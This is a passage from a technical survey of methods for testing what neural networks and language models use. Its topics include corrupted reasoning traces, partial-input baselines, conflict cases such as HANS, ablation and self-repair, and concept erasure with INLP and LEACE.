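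More importantly, the reply tested the models on tasks that depend more on context. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", for example, a reader needs the word order to know who did the explaining. On problems of this kind, the normal model scored 73.5% and the shuffled one 62.9%. The average gap across six context-dependent tasks was 8.1 points. The small loss on GLUE was therefore partly due to GLUE itself, as Sinha and colleagues had suggested. Results still vary by task. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same models on word analogies and found only slight differences, some favouring shuffling.

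### Training on wrong reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. If the trace helps because its steps lead to the answer, training on wrong steps should make the answers worse. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. In the corrupted version of the data, the record in each example came from a different maze than the one shown.

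On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct records solved 79.9% and the one trained on swapped records solved 83.3%. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0%. With a different set of training mazes, the model trained on swapped records solved 89.1% and the one trained on correct records solved 56.2%. Training on records therefore helped a great deal, even when they described the wrong maze. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the records, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. It is unclear why irrelevant records help, but writing a long record may give the network more computation before it has to commit to a path.

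Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that swapped traces did not help. Their small transformers solved artificial school problems in which each quantity, such as the number of organs in all the animals of a salt marsh, depends on others. A program could check every step. They trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
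|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped traces scored 81.7%, but a model with no traces did better, because the network can solve the shorter problems without writing anything down. On longer problems, both models did little better than always answering 0, which is right about 15% of the time. Without the last row, a reader could easily conclude that the content of the traces did not matter.

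The scrambled traces kept much of their original information. The checking program rejected every trace written by the model in the second row, yet that model was as accurate as the one trained on correct traces. Only the opening sentences were unreadable, and even they contained the right names and numbers. The remaining steps were intact, so an invalid trace can still contain most of a valid calculation.

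Later training can also hide the effect of corruption, much as fine-tuning did for shuffled pretraining. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, put realistic mistakes into the traces used to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. Accuracy was 43.6% with correct traces and averaged 13.8% when all the traces were corrupted. After reinforcement learning, both kinds of model reached about 60%.

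Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, so the model had learned something useful even from the corrupted traces. Misra and colleagues think it learned the layout of an answer. As evidence, they fine-tuned a model on eight three-line traces with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. The final score is therefore poor evidence of whether a model learned any arithmetic from the fine-tuning examples.

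Results for pretrained models are mixed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), incorrect traces gave the best answers on one question-answering dataset, correct traces on another, and no traces on a third. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces written by a language model could be better training material than correct ones written by people, even when the model's traces ended in wrong answers. The paper explains that the model-written traces resemble what the model being trained would write anyway. Correctness and familiarity both vary in that comparison, so it cannot show that wrong reasoning is harmless.

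### Wrong labels in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. In 2022 Min and colleagues replaced the answers in such examples with random ones. This barely lowered the scores of the twelve models they tested, including GPT-3. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to format them.

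Even with random labels, however, a model that recognises film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" can do the task from what it learned in pretraining. In 2023 Wei and colleagues made the examples contradict that knowledge by reversing every label, so that good reviews were marked "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but the largest ones followed the reversed labels, and their accuracy against the true labels fell well below 50%. The largest models were therefore using the labels in the examples, which random labels could not reveal because they gave the models no alternative rule to follow.

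### Answering from half of the input

In natural language inference, each example is a premise sentence followed by a hypothesis sentence. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. A partial-input baseline, which is a classifier trained on only part of the input, tests this. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports such baselines for ten datasets.

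*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. This was because of how people had written the hypotheses. When asked to contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping. When asked to write something the caption implied, they replaced "dog" with "animal". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar flaws in inference data written by language models.

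Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test into examples this classifier got right and examples it got wrong. One of the best models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that used only the simple classifier's cues would get almost everything in the second group wrong, so the 72.7% score is also evidence that the tested model used the premise.

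In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise. They took examples whose hypothesis probably gave away the label and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the new premise, she rides an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

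On SNLI, RoBERTa gave the new label for 76–90% of the edited examples in five of the six kinds of label change, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases from both sentences got 16% of the edited examples right. RoBERTa learned to use the premise in most cases despite training on flawed data.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a partial-input baseline has the same weakness as ROAR. It is a different network, so it shows what the data contain and not what the original network does. Deleting the premise only at test time keeps the original network but gives it an unfamiliar input. Elazar and colleagues instead replace the premise with one from another example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated,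 so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer to "neutral". They found that models often used the whole input even when the data contained strong cues, but this varied a lot between datasets. GPT-3 changed its answer less often as more solved examples were added to its prompt, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test went up.

Success with half of the input is harder to interpret for stronger models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7% of a set of school science questions. Some of the models' reasoning traces described crude tricks. The options for one question, about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass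 bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

More often, the traces described recalling facts or working out the missing question. When a model guessed a science question in its trace, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. The options still contain information about the question that these models can use, and using it requires some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The traces are weak evidence, because a trace may not describe how the network reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the same idea to find faulty questions automatically. Several models answer from the options alone and guess the question, and another model judges whether the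 guesses are right.

### Minimal pairs and conflict cases

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one relevant fact, such as "the man with the children" and "the men with the children". A model that uses the number of the subject should prefer "waves" after the first and "wave" after the second. This change in preference is more informative than a fall in the score, because the proposed structure predicts a particular change rather than just worse performance. Both inputs are also ordinary English, so neither should be unfamiliar to the model.

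A pair is most useful when it separates rival explanations. In a conflict case, two strategies that agree on most inputs give different answers. The best-known collection of such cases for language inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI relied on three simple rules, each of which usually gives the right answer there:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is … | Premise | Hypothesis |
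|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rule gives "entailment" in every row, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis in any of them. HANS also contains sentences for which the rules are right. A model that processed the sentences correctly would do well on both kinds, and a model that could not process them would do badly on both.

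BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, was right on nearly all the sentences where the rules work. Where they fail, it was right on no more than about a fifth for any of the three rules, which is far worse than guessing and is what we would expect from a model that followed the rules. This pattern is much clearer evidence of that strategy than a low average would be. However, it does not show that BERT cannot learn a better one. MultiNLI contains few examples that contradict the rules, and when McCoy and colleagues added some to the training data, BERT did well on HANS.

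Conflict cases can also reveal differences between networks with similar scores. In 2020 McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. But when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Puduppully and colleagues used a conflict case on their school problems. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on such problems calculate only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as a sign of planning. But in training, the answer was always the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model that just worked towards the end of the chain would also appear to leave out everything unnecessary.

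To separate the two strategies, the researchers kept the text of the problem and asked about a different quantity. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. On problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities lay on the way to the old end of the chain, as expected if the model was using the simpler strategy. Puduppully and colleagues take this as evidence against planning, but more than 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps. The model seems to have adapted to the new question most of the time and otherwise kept computing toward the old end of the chain.

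### Estimating the effect of a concept

Minimal pairs usually test whether an answer changes, but researchers may also want to know by how much. Write f(x) for a model's output on a text x, and x′ for the same text after an edit that changes only the concept C. The effect of C on that text is f(x′) − f(x), and averaging over many texts gives:

average effect of C = mean of [f(x′) − f(x)]

If a model predicts four stars for "Delicious food, slow service" and two for "Bland food, slow service", the effect of changing the food from good to bad is −2 stars. The formula requires an x′ that differs from x only in the concept.

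To build the 2022 dataset CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues asked people to write such texts. The writers took real restaurant reviews and changed what a review said about the food, service, noise or atmosphere, keeping the rest as it was. Other people then rated each version overall and on each of the four aspects, which helps show whether an edit changed anything else. Researchers can use CEBaB to test methods that try to estimate a concept's effect without an edited text, by comparing the estimate with the change in a model's output between two versions of a review.

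Fixed templates, such as "The [noun] is here", give more control over the edit but cover only a narrow range of language. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) therefore edited natural Spanish sentences automatically. To change the gender of a programmer, their program turned "el programador talentoso" into "la programadora talentosa", changing the article and adjective along with the noun to keep the sentence grammatical. The measured effect of changing one fact can thus include the effects of several changes in wording.

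The same edits exposed a weakness in probes. In natural text, a noun's gender correlates with the topic of the sentence, so a probe can partly guess gender from the topic. The edits break this correlation, producing sentences such as "the man gave birth to six babies". Probes that predicted gender from representations of whole sentences were right more than 90% of the time on the original data, but only about 60% when the researchers included the edited sentences. Such sentences may also be unfamiliar to the model, so breaking a correlation can bring back the first confound in corruption tests.

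Human writers often change more than they need to. In the example about the ox, Srikanth and Rudinger changed both the place, from a field to the Sahara, and the action, from walking to riding. The new label depends on both changes, but a model might have responded to only one. Two more versions, each with a single change, would show which one the model responded to. Edits that should not change the answer are also useful, such as moving the girl from a green field to a green meadow. If the model's answer still changes, the model is reacting to any change in wording.

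### What a correct change in the output leaves open

A model can pass every pair in a test and still use a rule other than the proposed one. For example, a model that always takes the first noun as the subject will pass any number of pairs like the one about the man with the children. It will fail on "near the children, the man waves", but the test will reveal this only if it includes such a sentence. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) point out in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that tests of inputs and outputs can reveal only the failures that their datasets cover, and that no finite dataset covers them all.

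Even a model that gave the right answer on every possible input could compute it in any of several ways, as the networks for clock arithmetic did. Changing "man" to "men" shows that the output depends on the number of the subject. But the change affects the activations at that word from the first layer on, and then those at later words. Every part of the network that carries the information changes at once, including parts that have no influence on the verb. To find out which parts matter, an experimenter has to keep the input the same and change the activations.

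## Removing components of the network

The simplest way to change the activations is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. The component may be a single unit, an attention head (one of several parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) or a whole layer. The experimenter runs the network on a set of inputs, makes the replacement, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the new outputs with the old ones.

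### Choosing the replacement value

Later layers respond to a zero just as they respond to any other number, so no replacement value simply means "nothing". Researchers mostly use one of these:

- **Zero.**
- **Mean.** The component's average activation over a set of inputs.
- **Resampled value.** Its activation on another input, chosen at random.
- **Counterfactual value.** Its activation on a matched input that lacks the fact of interest, such as the same sentence with different names.
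- **Optimised constant.** The one fixed value that changes the outputs least over the set of inputs, which researchers find by training.

The choice of replacement value can change which of two units appears more important. Suppose unit A in an image classifier is 10 on the 10% of images that show a bird and 0 on the rest, and the network answers "bird" whenever A is above 0.5. Unit B is 9 on half of the images and 11 on the other half. The network works normally while B is above 5 and gives a wrong answer whenever B is lower. The table shows how many answers change with each replacement value.

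| Replacement | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 100% |
| Mean (1 for A, 10 for B) | 90% | 0% |
| Resampled value | 18% | 0% |
| Optimised constant | 10% | 0% |

Replacing each component's value with zero makes B look essential and A look minor, while replacing it with its mean makes A look essential and B look useless. The network uses the information in A, but it only needs B to be large and ignores whether it is 9 or 11.

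Whether zeros or means do more damage also varies between real networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing units' activations with their means did more damage to image classifiers than replacing them with zeros, perhaps because many units in those networks are at or near zero for most images. In the language model GPT-2 small, zeros usually do more damage.

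*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains such differences by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. For example, setting A to 1 spoofs the network into treating every image as a bird. Zeros, means, resampled values and optimised constants carry no information about the current input, so they delete the same amount. If one of them does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

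They measured this on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom went out, Ann gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "Tom". For the median component, the loss with an optimised constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of that with means and 17.7% of that with resampled values. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods on this task was therefore due to spoofing.

Even the loss with the best constant depends on the inputs. If half of the images showed birds, setting A to 0 would change half of the answers instead of 10%.

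### What a fall in the score supports

If the score falls, the component mattered for these inputs and this replacement, but the fall does not show what information the component encodes. Setting B to zero ruins every answer, even though the network uses nothing that B encodes about the image. In a language model, a head that tracks word positions might be necessary for choosing between "wave" and "waves" without encoding whether the subject is singular.

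A large ablation can also lower the score just by leaving the network with less capacity. Two controls help rule this out. Removing the same number of random components, preferably from the same layers, shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Testing the ablated network on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is specific to the task being studied.

### Selective units that seemed unimportant

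Many researchers have looked for units that are active mainly for one class of image, since it is natural to think that the network uses such a unit to recognise that class. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a measure of class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The measure is 0 for a unit equally active for every class and 1 for a unit active for only one.

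A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from removing it. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits. In networks that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

The score they used averages over all classes, which can hide severe damage to a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Across units, selectivity did predict the damage to the worst-affected class.

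They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The damage therefore depended on which units were removed, not only on how many. Some difference from random removal was inevitable, though, because the search selected units for the harm their removal did.

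Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared ablation with probes in four image networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal-sized groups by their selectivity for the class and their average activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the whole group to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

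The probes did best on groups that strongly preferred the class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. But zeroing the groups that preferred other classes did not affect recognition of the class, and zeroing many of the groups that preferred it had little effect. In all four networks, zeroing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage, though other groups also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

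These results show that high probe accuracy is a poor predictor of the effect of zeroing units. They are weaker evidence about whether the network uses those units, because zeroing hardly changes a unit whose activation is already close to zero. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on images of the target class, where units that prefer other classes have relatively low activations. The network could still use those low activations as a sign that the image belongs to the target class. Replacing them with activations from images of other classes would test this.

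*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units. Researchers have to intervene during training to find that out.

### When removing a component changes nothing

If the score does not fall, the network does not need the component to reach that score on these inputs with this replacement. The network may still use the component, because the score may be too coarse to show the effect, as it was for the bed unit, or the replacement may be too close to the original value.

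A component may also be redundant. In one network described earlier, both hidden units hold a copy of the input a, and the output is the larger of the two. Setting either unit alone to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 makes the output 0 even when a is 1. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Removing components in pairs reveals this, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and if there were three copies, removing any two would still leave one.

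*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose joint removal produced a chosen pattern of impairment. In the 50 sets with more than one head, no head produced the pattern when removed alone, partly because the search stopped at one head if one was enough. Restoring heads gave evidence that depended less on the design of the search. With the heads removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the best single head that the researchers tried raised this to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8, close to the 8.5 of the intact models.

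### Self-repair

In the redundant network, the second unit does the same thing whether or not the first is there. In real networks, later components often change what they do after an ablation, which can partly compensate for the removed component.

In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The last step turns this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure a component's direct contribution, which is the amount its own output adds to a particular word's logit.

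Suppose a head contributes 3 units to the correct word. After its removal, later components contribute 2 more than they did before, so the logit falls by only 1:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution = −1 − (−3) = 2

The 3 measures what the head adds in the intact network, and the 1 measures what happens when the head is missing, so neither is the head's true importance.

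In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Some later feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, had been lowering that answer's logit and now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching networks to cope with missing parts.

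Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several sizes and families and tested them on ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of words or word pieces to which it contributed most. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every kind of model, but it was usually incomplete. Its size also varied widely, even for the same head, from almost zero on one word to more than the head's whole contribution on another.

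When a head is removed from a transformer, normalization can make up for part of the loss without another component taking over. Before the last step, the transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For one head that showed this well, amplification occurred on 91% of the words when Rushing and Nanda replaced its output with resampled values, 99% when they used means and 100% when they used zeros. They roughly estimate that, across many layers, this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution. In a few cases, zeroing a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct word.

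### Backups and counterweights

A loss of 1 instead of 3 can also occur when a later component partly cancels the head's effect in the intact network. Suppose the head adds 3 to the logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 2. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1, which was the head's net effect before the removal. No other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this.

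In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' signal gradually instead of removing it all at once. If a later component is a backup, it should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should change in proportion to the signal, even when the signal is only slightly weaker than normal.

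Researchers examined 81 later neurons and combinations of neurons, and 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths of the signal predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This favours the view that these components act as counterweights, which respond gradually, over the view that they act as switches, which respond abruptly. However, the evidence covers only one task, and the researchers had picked components connected with words such as "true" and "false". Other smooth curves might also fit the responses.

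Results from different ablations are hard to compare because the effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for the true version of a statement and 2 for the false version. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between them, and setting it to 2 reverses the signal for the true version. An experimenter who sets it to 0 may mean only to delete the signal, but this moves the activation twice as far from the midpoint as a full reversal does.

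This kind of opposition also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just added. When they changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers have found self-repair, so it cannot fully explain self-repair.

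### How complete the compensation is

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The task was again to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the score was the difference between the names' logits. They removed a similar direct contribution from each model by ablating heads that copy the correct name. Then they repeated the ablation while holding other heads at their normal outputs, so those heads could not respond.

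| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The "suppressing" heads lower the logit of a name that the model already favours. "Backup" here means any other head whose response helped, so it may include counterweights.

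The smallest model more than made up for the damage, so its score rose slightly. When both kinds of head were held fixed, it lost nearly the full amount. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary ablation would have concluded that the copying heads did nothing. The largest model repaired only about a third of the damage, mainly because it had less suppression to release and its other heads restored less on balance.

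The trend is not perfectly smooth, and it comes from one task with sentences built from templates. We also cannot simply subtract one column from another, because holding a head fixed affects the components after it. That is probably why the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost more than the researchers had removed. Still, the results show that the same ablation score can mean different things in models of different sizes.

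### Unnatural internal states

Compensation makes a component look less important, while spoofing usually makes it look more important. Both can happen when an ablation puts the network into a state that no natural input would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work. Replacing a component's activation with one from a real input reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a natural value for one head may be inconsistent with the values of the others. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros as replacement values or keeping the final normalisation fixed during the ablation. Experiments that swap activations between inputs have the same problem.

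### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long had to infer the functions of brain areas from the effects of damage. If an injury impairs a patient's speech but not their arithmetic, the injured area may serve speech, or speech may be more sensitive than arithmetic to brain damage in general.

A double dissociation rules out the second explanation. It requires two injuries, one that impairs the first ability but not the second, and another that does the reverse. In the standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

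The same reasoning applies to a network. In this made-up example, the scores are percentages:

| Heads removed | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 |
| Set 1 | 60 | 84 |
| Set 2 | 89 | 50 |

If both scores depended only on the network's general capacity, and neither could fall as capacity rose, the results would contradict each other. The grammar column would imply that removing set 1 left less capacity than removing set 2, and the arithmetic column would imply the opposite. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* uses this argument to prove that no single process of this kind can explain a double dissociation. Removing only set 1 would not have ruled out such a process, because the grammar test might be more sensitive to lost capacity.

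Some experiments on language models compare different kinds of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to feed-forward layers tended to produce vague, short or formulaic text, while damage to attention layers produced different symptoms. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests whether removing a component affects comprehension and production differently. To account for the severity of the damage, the researchers measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions overall. They withdrew one of their statistics after finding that a term shared by both scores explained it. A difference or similarity between two scores can be informative only if the scores are separate measurements.

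A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces one with a model of human memory that has no dedicated verbal or spatial parts, mainly by changing which features of the items the model encodes. The two sets of heads in the made-up network could belong to one mechanism that handles different inputs in different places. The scores also don't show what information the heads in set 1 carry, because ablation removes all of it at once. It could be the subject's number, the verb's position or something else that the grammar test needs.

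## Erasing one property from a representation

Concept erasure edits a representation so that a predictor, usually a linear one, can no longer recover a chosen property. The goal is to leave everything else unchanged. Ablating a component can be less selective, because several properties can share it. Suppose the sum of two units encodes whether the subject is plural, and their difference encodes the verb's tense. Ablating either unit damages both properties, but setting the sum to a constant while keeping the difference removes only the subject's number.

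### Projecting a property out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h. If the property has two values, the probe's weights give a single direction, w, scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along w: h′ = h − (h · w)w. The probe now gives every input the same score, because h′ · w = 0.
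3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually carry some of the same information. But each round also removes any other information that lies along w.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) presents mean projection, which uses the same formula but trains no probe. Here w points from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, so a single projection makes the two averages equal. Mean projection removed gender from word embeddings with one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. Its weakness is that a few extreme activations can pull a class's average away from most of its members.

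*LEACE* (2023) proves why equal averages matter. They are exactly the condition under which no linear predictor of the property has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss (the usual training losses are convex). With such a loss, a linear predictor does at least as well if each activation is replaced by its class average, and if those averages are all equal, the predictor has nothing to tell the classes apart. The paper's method, also called LEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a property with two values, it computes

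h′ = h − u × [uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [uᵀΣ⁻¹u]

where u is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together.

The table applies all three methods to the subject's number in a representation with two units.

| Subject, tense | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
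| Plural, present | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Plural, past | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 2) |
| Singular, present | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Singular, past | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 2) |

The probe that separates plural from singular by the widest margin uses only the first unit, so INLP starts by setting that unit to 0. A new probe can still classify three of the four cases from the second unit, so the next round removes that unit too, which also erases the tense. Mean projection and LEACE make plural and singular identical in one step and keep the tense. LEACE moves the activations by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

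LEACE's guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. If a unit is 0 for every singular subject and either 2 or −2, equally often, for plural ones, its average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet the rule "plural if above 1" is right 75% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that even when gender is hidden across a whole dataset, a probe trained only on the nurses in it can still recover gender.

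### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses. They erased one property at a time from BERT's last layer, where each activation has 768 numbers, and had BERT predict the word at each position from the edited activation. BERT could see the words in its input, so it was right about 94% of the time before any erasure.

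| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
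| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Dependency label (the word's grammatical relation) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not reduce the model's performance. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced it by 32 points. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by only about 4, so the loss did not come just from making the representation smaller. The experiment could establish little about dependency labels, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

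The other control tests whether INLP removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues added a short list of numbers identifying the correct label to each edited activation, and trained these numbers together with a new output layer. If BERT had lost only part of speech, adding it back should restore accuracy. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse classes but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. The test is lenient because the new output layer can learn to compensate for other damage. The extra training and labels also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been erased.

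The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it used part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word so that BERT had to infer it from context, erasing coarse part-of-speech classes lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a". Part of speech helps more in predicting conjunctions because English has few of them but thousands of nouns.

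The result for phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer and visible words. When words were hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered performance by about 1 point, and erasing them from some middle layers lowered it more. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them in the last one.

### Repeating the experiment with smaller edits

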